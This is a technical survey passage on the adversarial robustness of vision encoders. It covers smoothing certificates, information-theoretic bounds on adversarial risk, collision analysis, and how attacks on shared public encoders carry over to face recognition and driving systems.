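The right-hand side is the certified radius. With more than two classes, it becomes $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the winner and the runner-up. The system must estimate these shares from a sample, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty.

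The size of the change here is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. On the full ImageNet task, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures as correctly classified at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

These radii are tiny compared with a physical attack. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A sticker that covers 5% of it and changes each value there by 0.5 has an L2 size of

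$$\sqrt{0.05 \times 150{,}528 \times 0.5^2} \approx 43$$

The sticker's L2 size of 43 is about 135 times the certified radius of 0.32. Even changing a single pixel value by 0.5 exceeds that radius. Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem, because certifying a size of 43 at $p = 0.9$ would require a $\sigma$ of about 34 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no picture would be recognisable under that much noise. A guarantee that covers stickers has to limit the area of the change instead of its L2 size.

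Even the standard digital budget far exceeds 0.32, since changing every value of such a picture by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 12. A change of size 0.32, spread evenly, alters each value by about a fifth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store.

Certificates can still help to compare encoders. Petrov and Kwiatkowska smoothed linear probes on their fine-tuned versions of MOCOv2 and found three times the certified accuracy of the original at a radius of 0.935. That radius is near the test's limit of about 0.95, the most that a unanimous vote over 100,000 noisy copies can certify with $\sigma = 0.25$.

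### Smoothing an embedding

A majority vote over noisy copies of an input works for classes but not for embeddings, because no two copies have exactly the same embedding. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead uses a smoothed encoder $\bar{g}$ that outputs the centre of the smallest ball containing at least half of the noisy embeddings. An attacker has to move most of these embeddings to move the centre far.

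Now suppose that a ball of radius $R$ around $\bar{g}(x)$ contains more than half of the noisy embeddings for *every* permitted change to $x$. Then for any altered input $x'$,

$$d(\bar{g}(x), \bar{g}(x')) \le 2R$$

The proof starts with the smallest half-ball for $x'$, whose radius is at most $R$ because a ball of radius $R$ already contains more than half of the noisy embeddings of $x'$. The half-ball contains at least half of them, so the two balls share a point. That point is at most $R$ from each centre, so the centres are at most $2R$ apart.

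The system finds $R$ with the same normal-distribution formula as before. For perturbations up to 0.32 with $\sigma = 0.25$, and ignoring a small allowance for sampling error, the ball must contain about 90% of the noisy embeddings of the clean picture. Kumar and Goldstein approximate the centre with the sampled embedding whose median distance to the others is smallest. This weakens the bound to three times the measured radius, at 99% confidence with their settings. Petrov and Kwiatkowska adopted the method because it doesn't depend on gradients, and they report the result as a universal quantile so that encoders with different scales are comparable. Their fine-tuned MOCOv2 encoders did better on this measure too.

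All of this applies only to the smoothed encoder, and smoothing is slow. Petrov and Kwiatkowska used 10,000 noisy copies of each picture to find the centre and another 100,000 to certify it. That is fine for a laboratory comparison but probably too slow to run on every frame from a vehicle's camera.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, have brought the idea to current image-and-text encoders. They average the noisy embeddings instead of finding a centre, and prove a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the clean embedding and the smoothed embedding of the attacked picture. Let $\hat{S}$ be the average similarity between noisy and clean embeddings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The similarity stays at 0.5 or above for any change up to

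$$\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(\hat{S}) - \Phi^{-1}(0.75)\big)$$

At $\sigma = 0.5$, the average radius was 0.10 for CLIP and 0.009 for EVA-CLIP, a related encoder. Adding a small noise-removal network before the encoder and a correction step after it raised these to 0.46 and 0.36. SigLIP 2 had the largest average radius, at 0.51.

Attacks by Xia and colleagues on the protected encoders show how cautious the certificates are. At an L2 size of 4, about nine times the average certified radius, 58% of CLIP's embeddings stayed above 0.5 under the stronger of two attacks. At a size of 8, ordinary PGD left 80% above 0.5, while the stronger attack, which adapts its step size, left 5%. The encoder and budget were the same for both attacks, so a robustness figure is close to meaningless without the name of the attack.

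And is a similarity of 0.5 enough? For a face check it isn't. Let $\gamma$ be the guaranteed similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings, and $a$ the similarity between the clean embedding and a stored template. Xia and colleagues' geometry puts the attacked embedding's similarity to the template between

$$\gamma a - \sqrt{(1-\gamma^2)(1-a^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma a + \sqrt{(1-\gamma^2)(1-a^2)}$$

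With $\gamma = 0.5$, a man's similarity to his own template could fall from 0.8 to −0.12, and a stranger's similarity to it could rise from 0.1 to 0.91. Both values are on the wrong side of the thresholds in the two surveillance designs described earlier, 0.35 and 0.72. Preventing a missed match for the man would require a guaranteed similarity of about 0.84 at the lower threshold and 0.99 at the higher one. A certificate for an embedding is therefore useful only once someone has worked out how much similarity the head requires.

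### When two pictures are nearly the same

Breakaway risk and nearest-neighbour accuracy depend on what Petrov and Kwiatkowska call the self-similarity assumption. They argue that an altered picture looks the same as its original, so its embedding should be closer to the original's than to any other picture's, however similar. They add that very similar pairs are rare in a varied collection. Both points are plausible for random photographs, but images from roads and identity checks include many near-duplicates.

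Taken literally, the assumption can't always hold. If two pictures differ by no more than $2\epsilon$ at any value, the picture halfway between them is a permitted alteration of both. Its embedding would have to be closer to the first picture's embedding than to the second's, and also closer to the second's than to the first's, which is impossible for any encoder.

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the halfway argument applies to pairs of images that differ by up to 0.10 at each pixel value. Two frames from a camera waiting at a red light could easily be that close, and confusing them does no harm. Up close, however, speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 differ by almost the full range from black to white along part of one digit, so the argument doesn't apply and a good encoder should keep them apart. Far away in poor light, the strokes blur and the contrast may drop below 0.10. The images then no longer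 contain enough information to separate the signs reliably under attack. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) makes the general point that overlap between classes limits the certified accuracy of any classifier. The remedy is a sharper camera or a decision made closer to the sign, since more training can't supply the missing detail.

If a sticker fills in the open side of the 3 on a 30 sign, a person will also read the sign as 80. The encoder is then right to move the embedding, and a measure that counts this movement as a breakaway treats a correct response as an encoder error.

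Twins pose the opposite problem. Separate photographs of two twins differ in lighting, hair and pose by much more than 0.10 at many pixels, so the assumption can hold. But their embeddings may be so close that both pass the same threshold before any attack. An altered photograph of one twin can then stay closest to its own original, with no breakaway, and still unlock the other twin's phone. Wang and Liu prove a related result, that their robust radius shrinks as two pictures' embeddings become more similar. In their tests, a blurry picture of a deer had a much smaller radius than a clear picture of a dog.

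Face databases also hold many photographs of the same person, and encoders such as FaceNet are trained to place them close together. If the nearest neighbour of an altered photograph is a different photograph of the same man, the result counts as a failure under nearest-neighbour accuracy, even though the identity check still identifies him correctly.

Embedding distance may be part of the problem, since it need not match what people find similar. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that fine-tuning CLIP and DINO against perturbations of 4/255 brought their distances closer to human judgement. That makes the self-similarity assumption more reasonable for encoders fine-tuned this way than for standard ones, but it doesn't solve the problem of telling twins apart.

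For face recognition and autonomous driving, it makes more sense to exclude pairs that show the same person or the same sign, and to report the closest pairs of different people or signs separately from the average. This requires labels for the cases where mistakes matter most. The 2022 averages are not a substitute, because they come from random pairs in a collection that contains no faces.

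## Measuring how much information survives an attack

Distance measures show how far an attack moves an embedding, but a large shift doesn't always destroy information. If an attack shifted every embedding by the same vector, a head that knew about the shift could subtract it. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure how much information about the picture the embedding retains after an attack. They also prove that when it retains too little, no amount of training can make a head robust. The proof is sound, but the numbers that researchers put into it are much less reliable.

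### Mutual information and the attacker's reach

Mutual information is the average amount that one variable tells an observer about another. For a picture $X$ and its embedding $Z$ it is

$$I(X;Z) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\,\ln\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

where $p(x,z)$ is the probability of picture $x$ and embedding $z$ occurring together. For continuous variables an integral replaces the sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats, and picking out one of ten equally likely classes takes $\ln 10 = 2.30$. An encoder that gave every picture the same embedding would carry 0 nats. One that sorted pictures evenly into ten possible embeddings would carry 2.30.

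Mutual information is a property of a whole distribution of pictures, so the attack has to be defined as a change to the whole distribution. Zhu and colleagues limit this change with an ∞-Wasserstein ball. The ∞-Wasserstein distance between the original and altered collections is the largest change to any one picture, when originals and altered pictures are paired to make that largest change as small as possible. A ball of radius $\epsilon$ therefore contains every collection an attacker can make by changing each picture by at most $\epsilon$. An ordinary Wasserstein distance limits the average change instead, so an attacker could leave most pictures alone and change a few beyond recognition.

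Representation vulnerability is the largest drop in mutual information that such an attacker can cause:

$$\mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g) = \sup_{X' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } X} \big[\,I(X;g(X)) - I(X';g(X'))\,\big]$$

The vulnerability is never negative, because the attacker may choose to do nothing. Measuring it requires no labels, and multiplying every embedding by ten doesn't change it, whereas raw distances between embeddings would grow tenfold. The attack budget can be defined with any distance between inputs, so the definition also covers inputs such as graphs of traffic scenes. Subtracting the vulnerability from the clean information leaves the worst-case information, which is what matters for the head.

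### From lost information to wrong answers

The adversarial risk of a classifier is the share of inputs for which some permitted alteration produces a wrong answer, or one minus its robust accuracy. For equally likely labels from a set $\mathcal{Y}$, Theorem 3.4 of Zhu and colleagues states that every head $h$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_\epsilon(h\circ g) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I(X;g(X)) - \mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g) + \ln 2}{\ln|\mathcal{Y}|}$$

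The proof rests on Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from incomplete evidence. Before any guess, the uncertainty about the label $Y$ is $\ln|\mathcal{Y}|$. A guess $\hat Y$ that carries $I(Y;\hat Y)$ nats about the label leaves $\ln|\mathcal{Y}| - I(Y;\hat Y)$. To clear up the rest, it is enough to learn whether the guess was right, which takes at most $\ln 2$, and, if it was wrong, what the true label is, which takes at most $\ln|\mathcal{Y}|$. If the guess is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

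$$\ln|\mathcal{Y}| - I(Y;\hat Y) \;\le\; \ln 2 + P_e \ln|\mathcal{Y}|$$

and rearranging gives a minimum for $P_e$.

In an attacked classifier, the label gives rise to a picture, the attacker alters the picture, the encoder turns it into an embedding, and the head guesses. Processing can't create information, so the guess carries no more about the label than the embedding carries about the altered picture:

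$$I(Y;h(g(X'))) \le I(X';g(X'))$$

Putting the right-hand side into Fano's inequality gives a minimum error for each attack. Zhu and colleagues show that the highest error over all attacks in the ball is exactly the adversarial risk, so the attack that leaves the least information gives the theorem. (Their appendix misprints the sign of $\log 2$ when it states Fano's inequality, but the proof uses the right one.)

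The theorem implies that robust accuracy is at most the sum of the worst-case information and 0.69, divided by $\ln|\mathcal{Y}|$. The highest worst-case information that Zhu and colleagues estimated for any robustly trained model was 1.08 nats, for a DenseNet121 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. This limits robust accuracy to (1.08 + 0.69)/2.30, or 77.0%. On a traffic-sign task with 43 equally likely classes, the same 1.08 nats would limit it to about 47%, since $\ln 43$ is 3.76. An encoder would have to keep at least 0.95 × 6.91 − 0.69 = 5.87 nats under attack to allow 95% robust accuracy among 1,000 equally likely identities.

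With two classes, as in the match or no-match decision of a face check, the theorem puts no limit on robust accuracy. Even if no information survives, the cap is $\ln 2/\ln 2$, or 100%, although a head with no information can only guess at random. This is partly because the proof always sets the uncertainty about whether the prediction is right to its maximum, $\ln 2$. A sharper form of Fano's inequality uses the actual uncertainty, and for two equally likely classes it would cap robust accuracy at about 80% if 0.2 nats survived. But the sharper form also sets no limit above 0.69 nats, and an encoder that reliably keeps just three equally common identities apart under attack already retains 1.10.

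A high worst-case figure does not guarantee high accuracy under attack with more classes either. Suppose an encoder gives each of ten classes its own embedding, and an attacker can exchange embeddings within five pairs, such as cat with dog and car with lorry. The attack that destroys the most information merges each pair, which leaves $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats and caps accuracy at exactly 100%. Yet the best possible head classifies only half the pictures correctly, because it must get one class in every pair wrong. The theorem also counts information of every kind, so an encoder that kept 5 nats about the weather and none about the sign would still have a high worst-case figure.

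Zhu and colleagues have a two-class result that works in both directions, but only for a toy model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud and the encoder outputs +1 or −1. If an attack lowers the best head's accuracy by 20 points in this model, the vulnerability lies between 0.02 and 0.08 nats. (The printed theorem swaps the two limits, as the derivation shows.) A low vulnerability guarantees a small loss of accuracy in this model, but nobody has shown this for real images.

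### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The theorem suggests a training method, which is to choose the encoder with the most worst-case information:

$$\max_g \; \min_{X' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } X} I(X';g(X'))$$

Zhu and colleagues trained an encoder with 64 outputs this way on unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. For comparison, they trained an encoder of the same design with a 2018 method by Hjelm and colleagues, which maximises the ordinary information and does not account for attacks. They then froze each encoder and trained heads on it with labels, either normally or with adversarial training. The attack was PGD with 7 steps and a budget of 8/255.

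| Encoder | Head | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Standard | Robust | 29.8% | 15.1% | 10.3% |
| Worst-case | Standard | 62.5% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
| Worst-case | Standard, stopped early | 51.6% | 27.5% | 13.5% |
| Worst-case | Robust | 52.3% | 31.5% | 25.2% |
| Supervised, standard | (trained together) | 86.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
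| Supervised, robust | (trained together) | 70.7% | 40.5% | 40.0% |

The first two accuracy columns are for a small two-layer head. With robust heads, the worst-case encoder reached 31.5%, compared with 15.1% for the standard one, and kept far more natural accuracy. This is good evidence that a head can't fully repair a weak encoder. But the head still matters a lot, since the same worst-case encoder scored from 14.1% to 31.5% depending on how the researchers trained the head.

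The supervised model was still 9 points ahead on CIFAR-10, and its lead was larger on handwritten digits (95.7% against 60.6%) and photographs of house numbers (65.4% against 40.2%). The attack also had only seven steps, and Huang and colleagues' 200-step tests showed that short attacks can badly overstate robustness. The experiment doesn't isolate the role of information either. Zhu and colleagues didn't include an encoder trained on attacked pictures with some other label-free loss, so the gain could come simply from training on attacked pictures.

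Zhu and colleagues also estimated the vulnerability of finished classifiers at the last layer before the output. Models with lower vulnerability tended to lose less accuracy under attack. For the robust models, the cap on robust accuracy was about 75%, and the measured value was about 50%. They call this reasonably tight, which seems too favorable a description of a 25-point gap. For standard models the cap was about 30%, but this is just $\ln 2/\ln 10$, the value the formula gives for ten classes whenever the worst-case information is zero.

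### When the information is infinite

An ordinary encoder is deterministic, and theorists usually treat pixel values as continuous. In that case the embedding can determine some property of the image to infinitely many decimal places, and the mutual information between the image and the embedding is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves this for deep networks, and *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews the consequences.

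An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can round every pixel value to a grid with spacing $2\epsilon$. Only finitely many pictures are then possible, so the information that remains after the attack is finite. Representation vulnerability subtracts this finite amount from an infinite one, so it is infinite for every such encoder and cannot be used to compare them. The theorem still holds if it is stated in terms of the worst-case information alone, because the rounding attack shows that this quantity is always finite.

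Because real pictures and computers are digital, the mutual information is finite in practice, but it can still be large. *GILBO* (2018) gives the example of a random number between −1 and 1, which keeps 26 bits, or about 18 nats, when stored in the common 32-bit format. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) likewise avoids an infinite value by treating images as discrete. Geiger explains that most networks give different embeddings to any two different pictures in a dataset, so the information for $N$ pictures is $\ln N$. For the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 that is 9.2 nats, whereas Zhu and colleagues' estimates for clean pictures went no higher than 1.75, so those estimates don't measure mutual information in the strict sense.

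Geiger argues that such estimates mostly reflect geometry. For example, an estimator that sorts embeddings into bins gives a low figure when the embeddings crowd into a few bins. This may be closer to what one wants for robustness, because a difference of a billionth between two embeddings is mathematically real but useless to a head. However, the estimate now depends on the size of the bins, so it is no longer independent of scale and changes if all the embeddings shrink. Some researchers instead study networks with built-in randomness, which can make the information finite. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) reports that estimates for networks with added noise still reflect geometry.

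### Errors in opposite directions

Zhu and colleagues estimate information with MINE, a method that Belghazi and colleagues published in 2018. A second network, the critic $T$, scores pairs of a picture and an embedding. Training adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched pairs}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

With unlimited data, this estimate cannot exceed the true mutual information for any critic, so it is a lower bound, whereas the theorem requires an upper bound. If the DenseNet121's true worst-case information were 1.6 nats instead of 1.08, the cap would rise from 77.0% to 99.6%.

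With limited data, even the lower bound isn't certain. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, explain that a few very rare mismatched pairs with huge scores can dominate the second average, and a sample will probably miss them. They prove that no method can guarantee a large lower bound from few samples without assumptions about the data. For MINE's kind of bound, $N$ samples can guarantee at most about $\ln N$ nats, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the information, as *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also concludes. This matters little at 1.08 nats, but a system for a million equally likely identities would need 12.4 nats to allow 95% robust accuracy, and confirming that would take about 250,000 samples.

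McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the theorem that MINE gives accurate estimates from a moderate number of samples. Zhu and colleagues rely on a different result, that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of samples grows. This result can't be used to decide whether a given dataset is large enough.

The search for the worst attack also adds error. For each batch of pictures, the algorithm alters the pictures with PGD to lower the critic's estimate, then adjusts the critic to raise it. If PGD fails to find the worst attack, the estimate is too high and the cap too lenient. If the critic fails to capture some of the information, the effect is the opposite. Because the error can go either way, the 77.0% is an estimate and not a guarantee.

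If anything important depended on this figure, I would worry most about the final step, where the algorithm keeps the critic fixed while PGD lowers the critic's score on the test images.

The critic is itself a neural network, so PGD may fool it without removing information from the embedding. The near-zero figures for standard models are equally consistent with this explanation and with a real loss of information.

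### Information about the wrong thing

Even a perfect estimate would leave open what the surviving information is about. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, point out that an attacked picture consists of the original picture plus the attacker's pattern, and that a model's output can depend on either. Under some assumptions, including that the two influences barely overlap, they split the information roughly in two:

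$$I(X';Z) \approx I(X;Z) + I(N;Z)$$

Here $X$ is the original picture, $N$ is the attacker's pattern and $Z$ is the model's output for the attacked picture $X'$. Across five attacks, the output shared clearly more estimated information with the attacked picture than with the original. Training a model to maximise the information its output shares with the attacked picture could therefore make it more dependent on the attacker's pattern. Zhou and colleagues instead maximise the information the output shares with the original picture and minimise the information it shares with the pattern, and they report better accuracy under several attacks.

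This is a strong objection to the training method but not to the theorem, which rules out robust heads only when information is scarce and guarantees nothing when it is plentiful. Later work sometimes overlooks this limit. In *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024) restate the theorem and add that a smaller vulnerability means better robustness, when it means only that the guaranteed minimum of errors is smaller. They also contribute a way to train embeddings that hide a private attribute, such as gender, and prove a trade-off between that privacy and robustness. The robustness part of their method still uses MINE and a PGD search, so the same doubts apply.

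### Newer estimators

Estimation has improved since 2020, though mostly on easier problems than this one. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer methods on data with known mutual information and found that no method was best on every problem. MINE and its relatives failed on raw CIFAR-10 images. On 512-number embeddings of the same images, MINE's error never exceeded 0.05 nats, which would move a ten-class cap by about 2 points. On raw images of handwritten digits, its error reached 0.40 nats, or 17 points. A newer method based on diffusion models worked better with large amounts of information but was numerically unstable on the 512-number embeddings.

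The good results come from pairs of embeddings whose pictures had only their class in common. Representation vulnerability involves a harder comparison, between an embedding and the raw picture it came from. Compressing the picture first, as Foresti and colleagues recommend in general, can only discard information, so it again lowers the estimate, whereas the theorem requires an upper bound.

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) addresses a different weakness, the lack of an accepted test for whether a neural estimate has failed. Its method repeats the estimate on subsets of the data, extrapolates to correct for bias, and either reports a confidence interval or flags the result as unreliable. Anyone who publishes a vulnerability figure should do at least this much. However, the method depends on the two variables sharing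 only a few underlying dimensions, and an embedding may share dozens or hundreds with its source image. The confidence interval also doesn't account for attacks that the PGD search missed.

### Counting collisions instead

Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, bound the performance of every head without estimating information at all. They look for collisions. Two pictures $u$ and $v$ from different classes collide if an attacker can alter both, within the budget, until the encoder gives them the same embedding. Any head must then treat the altered pictures alike, so the probabilities of classifying each one correctly under attack satisfy

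$$q_u + q_v \le 1$$

Suppose a test has 100 pictures in each of two classes, and a search finds 30 colliding pairs that share no pictures. Every head must then get the equivalent of at least 30 of the 200 pictures wrong, so robust accuracy on that test cannot exceed 85%.

If the search misses some collisions, the cap is weaker but still valid, which is a big advantage over the information estimate. The method also works for two classes, such as a stranger and the rightful user. If altered photographs of the two share an embedding, no threshold can separate them.

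For a linear encoder, the smallest budget that causes a collision can be calculated exactly. Under the L2 norm, it is half the distance between the two pictures, measured only along the directions that the encoder keeps. For networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero, Bhagoji and colleagues designed a search that solves a series of simpler problems, one for each pattern of active units. A modified version of PGD was far worse at finding collisions than this search.

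In tests on two-class versions of small image datasets, the first layer of ReLU units noticeably raised the lowest loss any head could achieve, and narrower layers made encoders less robust. Adversarial training helped. The networks had only three or four layers, and the search would have to be much faster to work on larger ones. The search also can't handle attention, so it can't be used on transformers such as DINOv2.

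## Whether a shared encoder's weakness reaches the systems built on it

An encoder's weakness matters to a passenger or an account holder only if it carries over to the finished product. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. Many products use the same few public encoders.
2. An attacker can study such an encoder without access to any product that uses it.
3. If an attack moves the embedding, the head's output changes.
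4. Therefore every product built on the encoder inherits its weakness.

The claim about the head is false as stated, because a head's output can stay the same when the encoder's output changes slightly, and changes in some directions don't affect it at all. The claims about sharing and access are better supported, although most of the evidence comes from research models rather than commercial cars or identity checks.

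### Sharing and access

Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* that relatively few organisations can train large encoders, and that they share them on public sites such as HuggingFace. Pulfer and colleagues call it standard practice to build on these encoders. Neither group names a vehicle or face product that does so. In driving, the clearest examples are prototypes, such as the models that MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) tested in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, which use vision encoders from the public CLIP and SigLIP families. In face recognition, the two surveillance designs described earlier both use ArcFace embeddings. But ArcFace is a training method, so two systems that use it can have different weights, and an attacker's copy of one may not closely match the other.

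The evidence on attacker access is much better. Pulfer and colleagues froze a small DINOv2 encoder and trained two heads on it, one to classify photographs and one to segment them (label every pixel). They then compared attacks on the encoder alone with attacks that used a head. The attacks typically changed a pixel's value by about 1% of the range from black to white.

| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
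|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Encoder only (patch embeddings) | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Aimed at the classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Aimed at the segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |

Access to the head as well as the encoder gave the attacker almost no advantage. An attack designed for segmentation left 41% of classifications correct, whereas the encoder-only attack ruined both segmentation and classification. The same system handled ordinary image damage well, with classification accuracy still at 95.8% under heavy JPEG compression. Encoder-only attacks also cut CLIP's accuracy at naming photographs from 56% to 0.03%. With PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, the damage was smaller on yes-or-no questions, where accuracy fell from 96% to 76%.

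Preprocessing and the choice of encoder both limit the attack in practice. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't survive resizing or flipping, and a face system rotates and rescales every face before encoding it. An attacker who knows the preprocessing could account for it when computing the perturbation, but they report no results for that case. The attacker also has to know which encoder the product uses. Perturbations made on one encoder seldom worked on an unrelated one, and transfer was unreliable even between different sizes of the same encoder. Inkawhich and colleagues did successfully attack DINOv2 using CLIP, but they aimed to fool a detector of unfamiliar inputs, not to change a sign class or a face match.

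### How much movement a head can tolerate

Suppose a linear head computes a score $s = w \cdot z + b$ from an embedding $z$ and accepts the input if the score is positive. If an attack moves the embedding by $\Delta$, the score changes by

$$w\cdot\Delta = \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the movement and the head's weights. The cosine is never larger than 1, so the change is at most $\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|$. With a weight norm of 2 and a movement of 0.3, the score can change by at most 0.6. An input that scores 0.7 is therefore safe, while one that scores 0.5 may not be.

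The input that scores 0.5 fails only if the movement is within about 34 degrees of the worst direction, so that the cosine of the angle between them exceeds 0.5/0.6. A movement at right angles to $w$ doesn't change the score, however large it is. In 512 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given $w$, with a typical cosine of about 0.04, so a random movement of 0.3 would change the score by only about 0.03.

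This makes the success of encoder-only attacks look surprising, because the attacker doesn't know $w$. Part of the explanation must be how far the embeddings move. Attacks can leave DINOv2's embeddings almost perpendicular to the originals, and a vector turned by 90 degrees without changing length moves by 1.4 times its length. The other part is probably that embeddings vary mostly in directions that carry useful distinctions, and heads learn to use those same directions.

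Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved the version for several classes. Let $f_j$ be the score of class $j$ and $W_j$ its weights. The prediction $y$ can't change if every permitted perturbation $\delta$ satisfies

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \;<\; \min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the embedding to the nearest decision boundary. Doubling all the head's weights also doubles its scores, so the distance doesn't change and the head is no safer. If the embedding moves farther than this distance, the theorem no longer guarantees that the prediction stays the same, but the prediction won't necessarily change. An encoder with a bad distance score may therefore still support a good product if the head has wide margins or the embedding moves in directions that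 don't affect the head's scores.

In a face check, the head can determine whether an attack on the encoder succeeds. Cosine similarity is a linear head whose weights are the stored template, scaled to length 1. If embeddings also have length 1, moving one by 0.3 can change the score by at most 0.3. If a man scores 0.80 against his own template, such an attack can lower his score to 0.50 at worst, so he still matches in the surveillance design with a threshold of 0.35. The same attack may make the system reject him in the design with a threshold of 0.72.

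To test the theorem, Nern and colleagues took encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, froze them, and trained linear heads for three new tasks. Every picture that met the theorem's condition survived the attack, but so did many others. With the CIFAR-100 encoder and a CIFAR-10 head, 13.4% of pictures met the condition and 42.2% survived. The 13.4% is an estimate because the team used an attack, not a certificate, to measure how far each representation moved.

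More worryingly, the ImageNet encoder was robust only on pictures like those in its training set. Under attack, its embeddings moved by an average of 1.27 on ImageNet photographs, 15.7 on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. Robust accuracy was 85% on a set of landscape photographs, where the embeddings moved by only 2.75, but 16% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on Fashion-MNIST. A robustness score from web photographs is therefore poor evidence about night-time road scenes or tightly cropped faces.

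### What fine-tuning does to the inheritance

The encoder has been frozen in the cases so far, but developers often adapt it. Pulfer and colleagues tested whether perturbations made on the public copy still work after the encoder is adapted. They adapted three encoders to ImageNet classification and measured accuracy under attack on ten easy classes.

| Public encoder | Frozen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
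|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Fine-tuning with LoRA gave hardly any protection. Full fine-tuning stopped most of the attacks, but only because it made the attacker's copy of the model out of date. An attacker who obtained the new weights or built a better substitute could resume the attacks.

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers on 21 public encoders, mostly older convolutional networks, and ran about 20,000 transfer tests. An attack using the public encoder alone was nearly as effective as a white-box attack, whether or not the developer had fine-tuned the whole network. For one ResNet-50, having the encoder's weights helped an attacker, on average, at least as much as knowing the target's full training recipe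 without having the weights.

This is hard to reconcile with the 92.4%. One likely reason for the difference is the amount of fine-tuning. Pulfer and colleagues used ImageNet, which has over a million pictures, while Arakelyan and colleagues used much smaller collections such as Oxford Flowers, which may leave the weights closer to the public version. Their success rate also counts every wrong answer under attack, including those on pictures the classifier would have got wrong anyway. And their claim to beat strong black-box attacks is based on a comparison with an attack limited to 10 queries per picture, though they say such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. The two studies agree that a product with a frozen encoder is easy to attack. To find out whether a fully fine-tuned one is too, a developer would have to test the actual product.

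Fine-tuning can also make the encoder itself more or less robust. When Nern and colleagues fully fine-tuned the hardened CIFAR-100 encoder for CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy rose from 71% to 94%, but robust accuracy fell from 42% to 4%. When they did the same with the hardened ImageNet encoder for Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 64%, because fine-tuning made the embeddings far steadier on pictures the encoder had not been trained for. They found no relation between the performance of a linear probe and that of a fully fine-tuned model.

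*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) found that linear probing preserved an adversarially pre-trained encoder's robustness better than other methods, whose robustness came mostly from further adversarial training. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves, for a simplified network, that downstream models can inherit robustness from adversarial pre-training and that ordinary pre-training can leave them without it. A system can therefore inherit its encoder's robustness much as it inherits its weaknesses, though careless fine-tuning can remove that robustness.

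### Robust and non-robust features

Why would a head rely on directions that an attacker can move so easily? In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that those directions carry real information. For two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $\phi$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big] > 0$$

It is robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

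$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

The shape of an ear might be a robust feature of cats. A faint texture that happens to be more common in pictures of cats would be useful but non-robust, because an attacker can add it to a picture of a dog without anybody noticing. In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures slightly so that a network classified them as another class, then relabelled them with that class, so the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still did well on ordinary ones, so the alterations must have contained features that predict the class in ordinary pictures too.

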